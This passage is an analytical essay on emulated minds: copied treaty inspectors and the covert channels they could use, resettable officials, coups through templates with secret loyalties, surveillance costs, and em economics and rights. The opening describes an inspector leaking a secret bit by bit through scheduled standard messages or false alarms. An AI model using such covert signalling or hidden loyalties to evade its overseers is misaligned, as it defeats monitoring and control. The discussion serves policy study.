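Even short messages can leak a secret over time. A team that sends one of 16 standard messages each day can reveal four bits a day, so an inspector could give away the missile site's location in five days. Resetting the inspectors wouldn't necessarily stop this, because they could agree on a schedule before the first save. Each fresh copy would find the site again, check the date, and send the part of the location scheduled for that day.

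The states could make it harder for an inspector to send coded messages by allowing only messages that both can check, at fixed times. If there has been no violation, the only true message is "no violation", so an inspector can send a code only by raising false alarms. The other state could disprove these and, after a few, demand a new inspector. Requiring both states to approve each alarm first would stop the codes altogether, but would also let a guilty state block a true alarm.

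Frequent resets also make some violations hard to see. If a laboratory moves one crate of equipment a week, no single copy will notice anything odd. The team could keep notes inside the sealed program, but the notes would contain the secrets that the resets are supposed to remove. It might be better to let each team run until it finishes a full inspection.

The scheme depends on several assumptions about the computer, which will probably stand for months in the country under inspection:

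- It runs the published program and nothing else.
- Nobody can read or change its memory, even by taking it apart.
- The cameras show the real laboratory and not a simulation of it.
- Erasing the inspectors leaves no trace of what they saw, and nobody has secretly copied them first.

Publishing the code helps with only part of this, because a hostile state could build a spying device into the chips or feed false pictures to the cameras. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that existing secure hardware has weaknesses, including side channels, meaning clues such as timing or power use that reveal what a chip is doing. They suggest splitting a secret among several hardware providers, so that any k of them would have to conspire to read it. If each provider that cheats has an independent chance p of being caught, all k escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. When they escape, each gets an equal share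 of the secret's value, and otherwise each pays a penalty C. Cheating doesn't pay if the secret is worth no more than

kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a provider that steals a secret has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and faces a penalty of 10 million dollars, it can be trusted with a secret worth up to 2.5 million dollars. If five providers would have to conspire, the limit rises to about 103 million. That would protect many inventions, but the secrets of a state's air defences may be worth far more to an enemy, and no court can fine a state that has used them to win the war. Splitting data among providers also protects a stored file better than a running inspector, because a computer usually has to bring the pieces together to run the inspector.

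The two states could build the computers together instead. Each could take chips at random from a shared batch and dismantle them to look for tampering. By the rule of three, if they found none in 300 chips, up to 1 per cent of the batch could still have been tampered with, so they would need to examine many more. They would also need to guard the finished computers for as long as the treaty lasted.

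## Government staffed by copies of saved minds

Shulman thinks copied officials could do much more than serve as treaty inspectors. He imagines a government that staffs its army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted mind and resets them all to the same saved state before each shift. It might have one such official for each ordinary resident, so a country with 10 million ordinary residents would also have 10 million officials.

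Shulman suggests that such a government could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, or limit experiments on emulations and the number of copies people make. It could also uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The method is the same in every case, and the result depends on whom the government saves and which orders that person will obey. If a president cancelled an election, all 10 million copies would arrest either the president or the protesters, depending on which the saved person would choose.

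*AGI and Lock-in* points out that a government able to prevent every revolution could still let the system change, but only in a few ways its founders approved, such as through elections or moral reflection. But residents would have very little privacy if each had an official watching them, and most liberal constitutions also protect privacy. A liberal government would probably want far fewer watchers and give them narrower jobs, such as guarding weapons laboratories and ballot boxes.

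### Coups and the need for cooperation

In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. He quotes George Orwell's *1984*, which gives four ways for a ruling group to fall: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt, a discontented middle group grows strong, or the rulers lose confidence in themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* has an overlapping list that adds ageing and new technology. Resets would help a ruler with some of these threats much more than with others.

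Restarting officials from the template every evening helps a good deal against slow conspiracies. Plotters have to sound out colleagues, agree on a plan and wait for the right moment, and daily resets force them to do all of this within one day unless they can leave messages for the next copies. Resets don't remove the risk of a sudden plot, however. Copies of one person need less time to trust each other, and if the template has a flaw, news that convinces one copy that the ruler must go may convince the rest within hours.

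Caplan observes in his lecture notes on dictatorship that in almost all dictatorships many other people have had a say, and a dictator who ignores them risks a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep the country running, and those people can refuse. If AI systems do the work, a leader needs fewer people's cooperation, and the public loses the protection that refusal gave it.

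The argument is about AI in general, but it applies especially strongly to copied minds. Suppose one person in 1,000 would fire on a peaceful crowd. A ruler who recruits 1,000 soldiers in the ordinary way gets about one who would do it. A ruler who can search 10,000 scanned people will almost certainly find at least one, and can fill the whole army with copies of that person. The ruler no longer has to persuade many ordinary people to do something nearly all of them would refuse to do.

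The same change makes a popular revolt much harder. *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes rebellions that succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside from those that succeed even though the government's supporters resist throughout. Reliable copies would end the first kind. The second could still succeed against a weak government, but not against one with far more weapons and officials than its opponents. This would help defend a constitution against fascist rebels, but it would also help a government defeat rebels who are in the right.

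### Loss of belief

According to Caplan, totalitarian governments had most to fear from doubters at the top of their own parties. After Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and let the party treat Stalin as a tyrant, which demoralised believers in the Soviet Union and abroad. Khrushchev's successors stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes. But as the leaders aged, it became hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over. In 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. He lost control of his moderate reforms, and six years later the Soviet Union no longer existed. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a short power struggle after Mao's death and abandoned much of Mao's programme.

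Caplan argues that these systems changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems had stopped working. Both were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He also doubts that better surveillance of the public would have prevented reform, because it would not have exposed the sceptics inside the party.

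Senior officials lost their faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Caplan's dilemma is that a totalitarian state needs foreign ideas to survive, but the people who collect them may stop believing in the state. A government can prevent this by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but sooner or later it falls so far behind other countries that they can remove it.

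Resets may offer a way round the dilemma, though Caplan did not discuss it. A government could send a copy abroad for a month to study a factory, have it write a report on the machinery, and end it before it told anybody how the factory's workers lived. The next official would be copied from a template who had never seen a foreign shop. This would work best for knowledge that can be written down. Skills are harder to pass on in a report, as with the tax inspector who couldn't explain why a set of accounts looked wrong.

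A minister also has to read the reports, and she can't do her job if she forgets them every night. If a hundred of them mention in passing that foreign workers own cars, she will notice. Resets therefore prevent loss of belief in the lower ranks but not among the few people who know the most. On Caplan's account, the doubts of such people ended the Soviet Union.

### Succession

A template never retires, so the government doesn't need to find new officials who share the old ones' beliefs. But a ruler who is an ordinary human being will still die, and resetting her staff may make her death more disruptive. Ten million officials who are personally loyal to her will all lose their ruler on the same day, and the first person to convince one of them that he is her rightful heir may convince them all.

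If the ruler is an em, backups protect her from accidents, and she can leave power to a copy of herself. A reader commenting on Econlib's *what the future* (2005), the blog post where Caplan previewed his chapter, notes that dynasties decline because the founder's children are usually less formidable, and suggests that human cloning might prevent this. A saved copy of the founder would prevent it far better than a clone, because it would have her memories and skills as well as her genes.

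The evidence on how much succession matters seems to conflict. Caplan treats succession as the main obstacle to lasting totalitarian rule. *AGI and Lock-in* contrasts this with an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Both can be right, because most dictators lose power before age becomes a problem. Suppose a dictator has an 8 per cent chance each year of being overthrown and a 4 per cent chance of dying. He lasts 1/0.12, or about 8 years, on average. Without ageing he lasts 1/0.08, or 12.5 years, a gain close to Sandberg's figure. If resettable officials cut the chance of overthrow to 0.1 per cent, a mortal dictator lasts about 24 years on average, and one who doesn't age lasts 1,000. Caplan was writing about men like Stalin and Mao, who had already made themselves nearly impossible to remove. Resets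 would put many more rulers in that position, making an end to ageing far more dangerous than Sandberg's average suggests.

### Conquest and new technology

Resets barely change the risk of foreign conquest. The Nazis planned a thousand-year empire but lost it in a war after twelve years, and a perfectly loyal staff would not have given them more weapons. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of Japan, which had almost completely given up guns during its isolation but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

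New technology can likewise favour new values, as when printing helped Protestantism to spread. Resetting the officials keeps their own values fixed, but it doesn't stop technology from spreading other values outside the government. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such changes matter mainly when rival groups are close enough in strength for a small advantage to decide who wins. A government that already dominated the world could ignore most such changes.

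That is why Caplan fears world government more than any invention. Without other countries, officials would have no better life to compare with their own, and the government could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 or more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thinks the risk depends on whether other independent countries exist. Shulman's proposal could eliminate them, since he imagines joint inspection teams growing into a single world authority. He thinks emulations might want one to escape a competition that forced everybody into risky changes to their own minds.

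Such a government could begin with only partial control. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant group might at first seek only enough stability to last a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for centuries. It could start by resetting the palace guard and begin resetting the police ten years later. Opponents might never find a moment when the danger looked great enough to justify a fight.

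### Whoever keeps the templates

A ruler who restarts the army from a saved file every night has to trust whoever keeps that file. If the keeper replaces it with a copy of himself, every soldier in the country will be a copy of him the next morning. He doesn't have to persuade anyone, whereas a general plotting against a human ruler has to win over dozens of officers, any of whom might report him.

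Some precautions would make it harder to replace the army by tampering with its saved template. If only a tenth of the soldiers restarted each night, the rest could arrest any impostors. Soldiers from one template could check the file's digital fingerprint before the next shift started, and the police could be copied from a different template held by a different keeper. The government could also require several people to approve any change to the store. But each precaution gives power to someone else, and the people who approve changes need guards, who are copied from the same store.

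The power to declare that an official's values have drifted is less obvious and may matter nearly as much. Suppose an official refuses to close a newspaper because the constitution forbids it. If a minister can declare that her values have drifted, he can replace her with a fresh copy within hours, without a trial. The replacement may also refuse, since she starts with the same respect for the constitution. If fresh copies keep refusing, the fault is probably in the order, so a careful government would send any order that two or three of them had rejected to a court. A minister who wanted the newspaper closed would then have to change the template, and other people could see him do it.

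A reset can also destroy evidence. If an official sees a minister take a bribe, he could have her reset to a state saved before she saw it. The government could keep each official's last state before a reset in sealed storage, so that a court could question it, and publish who ordered each reset and when. The sealed files would need guarding because they would hold everything the officials had seen, including residents' secrets.

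*AI-Enabled Coups* warns of this kind of hidden control, in which developers give AI systems secret loyalties. It also warns of small groups with sole access to powerful systems and of leaders who demand obedience openly. A template secretly trained to obey a plotter would be especially useful to him, because every reset would restore the secret loyalty along with the public one. The paper's remedies include having outsiders examine AI systems for such loyalties and making sure that no small group has sole access to the most capable systems. For templates, this would mean letting the opposition parties test the file before anyone made a soldier from it.

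### Resetting the ruler

Suppose the ruler exempts herself from resets, as rulers probably would. At the rate of drift assumed for workers, a 1 in 1,000 chance for each month of experience, her values have a 45 per cent chance of changing dangerously within 50 years in power. If she runs at a thousand times human speed to keep ahead of her ministers, she lives through those 50 years in 18 calendar days.

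What happens next depends on what her officials are loyal to. Officials loyal to whatever she wants now will follow her even if her aims change, so their own steadiness is no protection. Those loyal to the aims she had when she took power may one day have to remove her. A ruler who is sure of herself might choose the second kind as a precaution against her own decline, while one who worries more about a coup would choose the first.

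She could instead agree to regular restarts, which Formation Research, a group that studies how bad regimes might become permanent, proposes as a limit on digital rulers. A restart would return the ruler's goals to an earlier version that no longer fitted the world, giving other people a chance to weaken her hold on power while she caught up. The group notes that this works only if she can't alter her own design, since she could otherwise remove the restart. Somebody would also need the power to restart her against her will, and anyone with that power has arguably already overthrown her.

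A ruler who accepts restarts for the sake of stability has the same trouble catching up. If she returns each January to the state in which she took office, she forgets the promises she has made since then, which ministers lied to her and which wars she decided not to fight. In Hanson's economy, even the first reset would leave her twelve doublings out of date, like any year-old template, so she would depend on whoever briefed her. An adviser who had written ten of her briefings would know which arguments work on her, but she would not remember having met him.

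*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more modest role for a saved mind. An institution could store one or more people, or AI systems, who understood its purpose, and start them afresh only when officials met a case that the rules didn't settle. The stored judge would learn only what the case required, give a ruling, and stop. She would have no staff or career to protect and wouldn't run long enough to become attached to power.

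Suppose the founders of a democracy stored such a judge before anybody had copied a mind, and the country later asks her whether a candidate's million copies may each cast a vote. She has to learn what copying is, what copies cost and how often they disagree. She may say yes if she first hears that each copy is a conscious adult, but no if she first hears that a rich candidate can manufacture a majority over a weekend. Briefing several copies in different orders would again help, and the paper adds that the copies could discuss their answers and advise on how to brief further ones. At 5 dollars per run-hour, ten copies could each spend 100 hours on the question for only 5,000 dollars in total.

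A saved mind is better used as a judge than as a ruler, because being out of date matters less for a judge, who has time to study one question, than for a ruler, who must act every day. But she would hear only the cases that somebody brought. A government that wanted to rig an election could avoid asking her, so residents and opposition parties would need the right to wake her themselves. They would also need officials who carried out her rulings, because she would stop running after she ruled, and a president who controlled the army could ignore her decision.

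### What it costs to watch everyone

Officials who watch residents also need to be watched. Suppose they watch a share s of the residents at any time, with one official for each resident watched, and each layer of watchers needs a further layer r times its size. The total number of watchers per resident is then s + sr + sr² + …, or s/(1 − r). If officials watch a tenth of the residents and each layer is a tenth the size of the one below, the watchers equal about 11 per cent of the population. If they watch everybody and r is unchanged, the watchers equal about 111 per cent.

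The extra layers add little to the cost, because most of the staff are in the first layer. In a country of 10 million with an official for each resident, a million more officials watch those officials, 100,000 watch that million, and so on up to a single person in the eighth layer. The whole staff is about 11.1 million. Nobody watches the person at the top, and if a ninth layer were added, nobody would watch the person in it.

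Watching every resident of an em economy would take about 56 per cent of all the computing that residents and watchers used together. A watcher has to run about as fast as the person she watches, and a task copy needs 1.17 run-hours for each hour of work, so full surveillance would take about 1.3 run-hours for every hour a resident ran. Residents could not pay the taxes for this, because their wages barely cover hardware. Watching a tenth of them would take about 11 per cent of the computing, which is heavy but possible.

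Humans are much cheaper to watch than ems because they are slower. If 100 billion ems work at a thousand times human speed, watching 10 billion humans around the clock would use about a hundredth of 1 per cent as much computing as the ems do. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore seems right that a watcher for every human would take only a small fraction of a rich economy's output. According to the paper, in 2022 it cost about 10 dollars an hour to rent eight chips with probably at least the computing power of a human brain. At that price, one watcher costs about 88,000 dollars a year. If computing prices fell at the rates the paper gives, between 6-fold and 300-fold in a decade, the annual cost ten years later would be roughly 300 to 15,000 dollars. On the LessWrong memo's figures, an emulated watcher would cost thousands of times more, so a government in a hurry would use other kinds of AI.

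*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution would mainly have to stop people from gaining weapons that could destroy or defeat it, and from leaving for parts of space that it didn't control. The institution might also have to suppress certain ideas, though the paper describes this as unlikely if the officials are truly reliable. The paper expresses the least confidence about computer security, because under one central government a single hack might do damage worldwide.

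Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses layers of emulations for another purpose. Chapter 12 considers how an organisation of emulations could become more intelligent without losing its original values. It would try each enhancement on a few members first, and colleagues without the enhancement would examine them before anyone else received it. Less capable emulations would therefore supervise slightly more capable ones. If an enhancement changed someone for the worse, the organisation could restore that person from a saved state. But the plan depends on supervisors detecting deception by workers more able than themselves, a difficulty that also arises when a fresh copy tries to check an engineer with ten years' experience. Keeping each step in ability small makes this easier but slows progress.

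### What the officials would not know

Besides costing money, replacing officials with fresh copies each day loses local knowledge. A constable who has worked in one district for ten years knows which shopkeeper exaggerates and which quiet house is worth a visit. Most of that knowledge is never in the file, which is all a copy started this morning has to go on. If she spends the first hour of a 12-hour day reading it, the government also loses 8 per cent of her time. The government can let her keep her memories and have fresh copies supervise her, but then she is no longer the resettable official whose loyalty it tested.

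She also has little reason to try anything new. If she finds a better way to settle quarrels between neighbours, she won't be there next month to see whether it lasted. A human civil service learns partly because different people try different things in different towns. Ten million copies of one careful woman will tend to try the same thing everywhere, and any blind spot she has will be present in every town.

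Totalitarian governments had a version of this problem. Caplan points out that their officials were afraid to pass on bad news because a warning sounded like dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan grants that such governments did well at tasks that brute force could accomplish, and that Stalin got nuclear weapons remarkably fast by making them his top priority.

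Resetting officials to a saved state might make them more honest about bad news. A copy that will end tonight has no promotion to lose, and punishing it for an unwelcome report would hardly frighten the next copy, which wouldn't remember the punishment. However, selecting for loyalty over many generations may have removed people willing to tell a ruler she is wrong. Testers could stage disasters in which the loyal act is to contradict the ruler and reject templates who keep quiet, though a ruler who preferred flattery would not order the test.

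### Rulers among rival clans

Hanson expects em government to be less orderly than this. He agrees that strong central rulers are more feasible for ems than for us, because they can run faster than their subjects, put task copies in posts that need great trust, and use safes to reassure wary citizens. He expects em speeds to fall into groups about eight times apart, so a ruler one group above her ministers would have a working day to think over a question that they had to answer in an hour and a half. She could also put a copy of herself in charge of the treasury for the day instead of having to find an honest treasurer.

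But in his scenario the 1,000 clans that earn most of the wages also lobby and bargain as single units. He predicts that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of em cities and firms, and that the lobbying and constant policy changes would be expensive. To see why the coalitions would keep shifting, suppose three equal clans divide 90 million dollars by majority vote. Two of them agree to take 45 million each. The third then offers one of them 60 million and keeps 30 million, so both do better. The clan that has just lost everything can now offer the third clan 45 million. This can continue forever, because under any division two clans can gain by taking money from the other one. If each change costs 5 million dollars in lobbying and upheaval, six changes use up a third of the money.

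Human politics has this problem too, but human coalitions contain many people who are slow to organise and hard to sway. A clan of a hundred million very similar members can change sides in an afternoon. Hanson expects ems to try many policies to curb clan coalitions. Cities might commit to decision markets, in which speculators bet on the outcome of each possible policy and the city adopts the one with the best forecast. This commitment would leave a city with less to give to whichever coalition was in power.

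Hanson thinks that giving each em one vote would work badly, since a clan could win an election by making more copies. He considers it feasible to weight votes by speed instead. A thousand copies at human speed cost about as much to run as one copy at a thousand times that speed, and both would get the same number of votes, so a clan would gain nothing by running many slow copies instead of one fast one. But a clan could still gain votes by renting more computers, which favours the rich. The government would also need intrusive monitoring to know how fast each em was running.

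Staffing the government with copies of one template would end the bargaining between departments, but the other clans would see that a single clan held every post, including those in the army. They might refuse to pay taxes, move their copies to another city or demand officials of their own. If the ruler gave each large clan a share of the posts, coalitions would form inside the government again. If the ruler refused, she would need enough hardware and weapons to defeat all the other clans together, and no group in Hanson's scenario is that strong.

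## Effects on workers and on society

Clans would have so much political influence because employers would copy so few people. If 1,000 clans earn most of the wages in a world of 8 billion, only about one person in 8 million would have founded a major clan. Life for everybody else would depend heavily on what those founders are like and on who owns their copies.

### Who would be copied

Hanson expects ems to be about as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists are now. He infers their other traits from research on productive workers, and predicts that they will tend to be clever, conscientious, agreeable, outgoing and calm. He also expects them to be married, religious and early risers more often than people today. Because most will have minds aged 50 or more, he expects them to trust each other more and to lie and commit crimes less. In 2006 Hanson debated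 the scenario online with James Hughes, a bioethicist who had attacked it in a book. Hanson said in the debate that male ems might greatly outnumber female ones, because men now dominate the extremes of achievement from which employers would choose. He also said there would be almost no children, because copying a trained adult is much quicker than raising one.

These predictions extrapolate a long way from research on ordinary staff. That research may show that agreeable people do slightly better on average, but an employer who can test each candidate directly doesn't need to rely on the average. If the best surgeon in 8 million is bad-tempered, hospitals will probably copy her anyway.

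Testing also makes small differences matter far more. A firm that needs 1,000 human lawyers has to hire even the 900th best, because the best can only do one job. If testers find an em who works 2 per cent better than her nearest rival at the same cost, her copies can fill all 1,000 posts and the rival gets none. Individual wages become more equal, since nearly every working em earns close to the cost of hardware, but clan incomes become far less equal. Hanson also expects the big clans, who know each other very well, to discriminate against rare ones, making it harder for newcomers to break in.

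Opinions and habits become concentrated too. A religious belief held by one person in 1,000 has 8 million adherents worldwide, but if employers picked the 1,000 founders at random, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of them held it. Employers wouldn't pick at random, and would probably pass over anyone whose faith forbade scanning or working on certain days. One founder's fear of dogs could be shared by 100 million workers. Slate Star Codex imagines a bar where the barman and most of the customers are copies of Elon Musk, so the barman always knows what they want to drink.

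### Whether employers would want robots

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks employers would choose very different people. In a review of Hanson's book, Caplan asked why they wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with hardly any private life who serve without complaint. Hanson usually reasons that ems will do what people do now in similar circumstances, but this reasoning fails if the few people copied are unlike nearly everyone else. In a later post, Caplan (2016) estimated that at least 90 per cent of the book's details would then be wrong.

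Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan lowered his figure to 80 per cent. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reviewed the 23 passages Caplan had judged, set aside four, and counted 12 real disagreements among the other 19, or 63 per cent. Six of those 12 arose only because Caplan thought of ems as robot-like, and excluding those six lowered the figure to 31 per cent. Five pages are a small sample, but they suggest the dispute affects perhaps a third of the book's claims about economic and social life.

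Caplan (2016) bases his prediction on humans being in charge at the start. They would decide which brains to copy, and he thinks most would feel little sympathy for software, so the law would give ems no protection. He expects owners would then choose docile minds because they would be easy to frighten into obedience. Threats would also work better on copies than they did on human slaves. A slave owner who didn't know how much a slave could do might set the quota too high and punish people who were doing their best. An em's owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see how much they achieved, and punish any later copy that fell short.

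Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who aren't motivated by fear of torture. Caplan answers that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. His objection to the research is fair, but the example is weak evidence that terror makes people work well, because the scientists also had the ordinary motives of wartime and its aftermath.

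There is little evidence about docility itself. Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, found no data on whether buyers paid more for docile slaves. In personality research, docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which tends to make workers less productive, but also with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs.

Employers can look for exceptions to such averages, however. If they consider only the most docile person in every 1,000, they still have 8 million candidates, and if docility and skill are unrelated, the best surgeon among them is still superb. But if her docility saves three minutes of a supervisor's time on each 70-minute run, it cuts the cost by about 4 per cent, so a more rebellious surgeon who works 5 per cent better is the better bargain. For a palace guard, whose main duty is to obey, employers would strongly prefer the docile candidate.

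Even a very docile person gets bored, grieves and makes friends. So Caplan's stronger claim, that most ems would have little human personality, holds only if employers change people as well as choose them. Hanson's limited tweaks probably couldn't change them enough, but Shulman's selective training over many generations perhaps could.

Who owns an em matters as much as the em's character. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson points out that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first founders must therefore either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Volunteers could bargain for good terms only once, before the scan, and a thief or later owner might ignore those terms. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job that suited a slave.

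Human owners would also struggle to supervise fast workers. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, observes that an owner who checks once a day leaves fast ems unwatched for years of their own time. At a thousand times human speed, a day lasts nearly three years. The owner would need em managers, who might sympathise with the workers. Caplan's picture is therefore most plausible where a firm or government owns the templates outright and can keep reshaping them, while Hanson's is more likely where clans own their own copies.

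### Being poor and being owned

An em can be very poor without being a slave. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, and calls someone a slave when another person holds all of them. A free em might spend her whole wage on hardware and still choose her work.

Hanson's argument that low wages leave little profit in slavery depends, as with stolen labour, on how much the price of the work exceeds the cost of the hardware. If an hour's work earns an owner only 15 cents more than the computing costs, two minutes of a guard's time would cost more than that gain. But at the upper end of the wages Hanson allows, slavery could be very profitable.

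Hanson adds that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and puts them at about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objects that some of Hanson's historical statements are wrong and others disputable. The figure for the South is far too low, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as slaves.

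The argument from low wages also applies only to owners who want money. A ruler may want guards who can't resign, and a sadist may want a victim. Another of Caplan's readers imagines a religious group that runs a copy of a "sinner" in a simulated hell. Cheap hardware would make all of these abuses easier.

Task copies also lack the freedom to leave a job, which usually separates a poor worker from a slave. Hanson writes that the harder it is for people to change jobs, the more they resemble one kind of slave. A task copy lasts about an hour, owns nothing and runs on its employer's computer. He notes that a free em who falls on hard times can run more slowly instead of selling herself, but this protects the em who makes the copies more than it protects the copies. The copies would need somewhere to go, such as a public computer that accepted any copy and ran it slowly. Running each copy at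 a thousandth of human speed would cost about 44 dollars a year.

### Whether the workers would be glad to exist

Hanson thinks most ems would find their lives worth living. Their poverty needn't involve hunger, sickness, dirt or physical pain, and their virtual homes could be beautiful. Few would feel ashamed of being poor, because almost everyone they knew would be poor too. He also says productive people tend to be happier, so selection for productivity would favour happy workers. He counts the enormous number of ems as a large benefit in itself.

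Caplan replies that employers could bring back hunger and pain as threats. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says that if emulated minds (ems) are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". He doubts that they would be conscious, so he regards the scenario as excellent news for humans. Being wrong about this would be dangerous, because an exact working copy of a brain would beg for mercy just as convincingly whether or not it was conscious.

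Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the Slate Star Codex review, accepts that ems might be content, as the citizens of *Brave New World* are, but he thinks people value more than comfort and full employment. He worries most about employers tweaking ems' minds. An employer could give every worker the equivalent of a strong stimulant, since ems have no bodies to harm and a backup can replace any mind that goes wrong. If employers also controlled the part of the brain that produces pleasure, workers might never want to think about anything except their task, a condition Alexander considers more abject than slavery.

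In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that such workers would lose to more human ones. He argues that breaks raise output even in people who are already motivated, that people whose minds wander notice hidden problems, and that love and friendship help people build alliances. He doubts that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, would achieve more if a drug made him forget sex and daydream less.

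This defence applies better to persisting workers than to the task copies who do most of the work in Hanson's economy. A daydream about a better method is useful only if somebody remembers it, and an alliance has little value to a copy that ends within the hour. Hanson says he can't offer long-term assurances, and employers would have a reason to preserve human traits only while those traits were profitable.

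Asking the workers wouldn't settle the matter, because employers would choose or shape them to be satisfied. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest not creating any mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. To apply this rule, inspectors would need to examine how copies felt while working, as well as what they said about it.

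### The same fresh morning

Suppose the employer saves the surgeon's mental state on the morning after a week's holiday and starts every working copy from it. Each copy feels rested and is looking forward to the day. None has ever been bored by this job, because none remembers doing it. If a patient dies, only one copy grieves, and the next starts in the same good mood as the others.

But only one surgeon took the holiday that all the copies remember. If she was awake for 112 hours of it and a million copies then work for an hour each, leisure makes up only about 0.01 per cent of the waking hours since the holiday began. The memory may make each working hour more pleasant, but the copies' welfare depends almost entirely on what that hour is like. If it includes ten minutes of dread before the first incision, a million copies feel that dread, and a more luxurious holiday would not make up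 for it. An employer who cared about the copies' welfare could test copies from several saved mornings and choose a morning from which they enjoyed their work.

Other things are impossible however well the employer chooses. The surgeon never learns whether her patient walked again. She can't get better at an operation, apologise to a nurse she snapped at yesterday, or watch a friendship survive a quarrel. The world changes without her, as it does for the scanned man in "Lena". Because every copy of her is on its first day back, she also can't build up the months of small grievances that people often need before they resign or join a union.

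### Who answers for a copy's crime

If a worker's copy steals from a patient and ends an hour later, the court has nobody to imprison. The copy's clan, made up of copies of the same person, can pay a fine, as Hanson expects, but guilt is harder to divide among them. Bostrom and Shulman note that the law already holds people responsible for what they did when they were younger. They suggest that closely related copies might share responsibility in a similar way, since two copies can be more alike than one person is at 20 and 60.

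When the copies separated seems to matter more than how alike they are. If the surgeon planned the theft before her employer saved her at nine, every copy made from that state starts out intending to steal, and it would be reasonable to stop using the template. If the idea first occurred to one copy at half past nine, the others have done nothing wrong, though they might have done the same in its place. Any copy made from the thief after the theft remembers committing it and is no less to blame than the thief.

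Punishment may fail even when a court can find the culprit, because members of a group who will readily sacrifice themselves don't fear prison or being ended. Bostrom and Shulman suggest directing penalties at the group's goals instead, or at whoever created its members. For example, a court might fine a movement's campaign fund or forbid a firm to run more copies of a dangerous template.

### Counting votes

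Giving each copy a vote would make elections cheap to buy. At 5 dollars per run-hour, a candidate could spend 5 million dollars to run a million extra supporters for the hour it takes to vote. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society able to mass-produce minds for any cause must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who makes minds.

Hanson's alternative of weighting votes by speed would leave humans with almost no voting power. In the earlier example, 10 billion humans shared the world with 100 billion ems running at a thousand times human speed. Humans would have 9 per cent of the votes if each human and em had one vote, but only 0.01 per cent if votes were weighted by speed. If each original person shared one vote with all their copies, humans would have almost all the votes, and the clans that did nearly all the work would have almost none. The choice of rule would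 therefore decide who governs, and neither humans nor ems could be expected to accept the rule that favours the other.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If a lawyer made 999 copies, the lawyer and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote. This would stop candidates from buying elections by paying for copies, but it seems harsh on a copy who has lived apart from the lawyer for forty years and no longer shares the lawyer's views.

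A participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating each family of copies as a single citizen, with one vote and joint responsibility for crimes. Each family would govern itself however it liked. Another participant objected that a family could kill or abuse its own members, and that no clear line separates a copy from a child. The first participant then added a protection service for abused copies and a yearly quota of members who could leave to become separate citizens. Applicants over the quota could wait in storage, so a copy might have to stop running for years before it got its own vote.

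Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Requiring both to approve each law would stop a huge clan from outvoting everyone else and a large group of humans from ignoring a hundred million workers, but the chambers might agree on very little.

### What humans and copies would owe each other

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* starts from the principle that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. On that view, an em who is just like a human has as strong a claim to help as a human does. It may have a stronger claim to scarce resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, using it for the digital minds would sustain 120 times as much life.

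A task copy could have the mind of a 50-year-old, be one hour old, and have the potential to live for centuries. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if dying young is a great loss to someone who could have lived long, such copies may have a special claim to longer lives or some other compensation. This depends on whether ending a copy is a death, but a society that was unsure would have some reason to treat it as a possible death.

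Equal treatment quickly becomes expensive when people can copy themselves. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income of 20,000 dollars a year. Running an em at a tenth of human speed costs about 4,400 dollars a year, so one grant could support four copies, each of whom could claim a grant and make four more. The money would run out, or the grant would fall until it barely covered the cost of running an em, too little for a human to live on.

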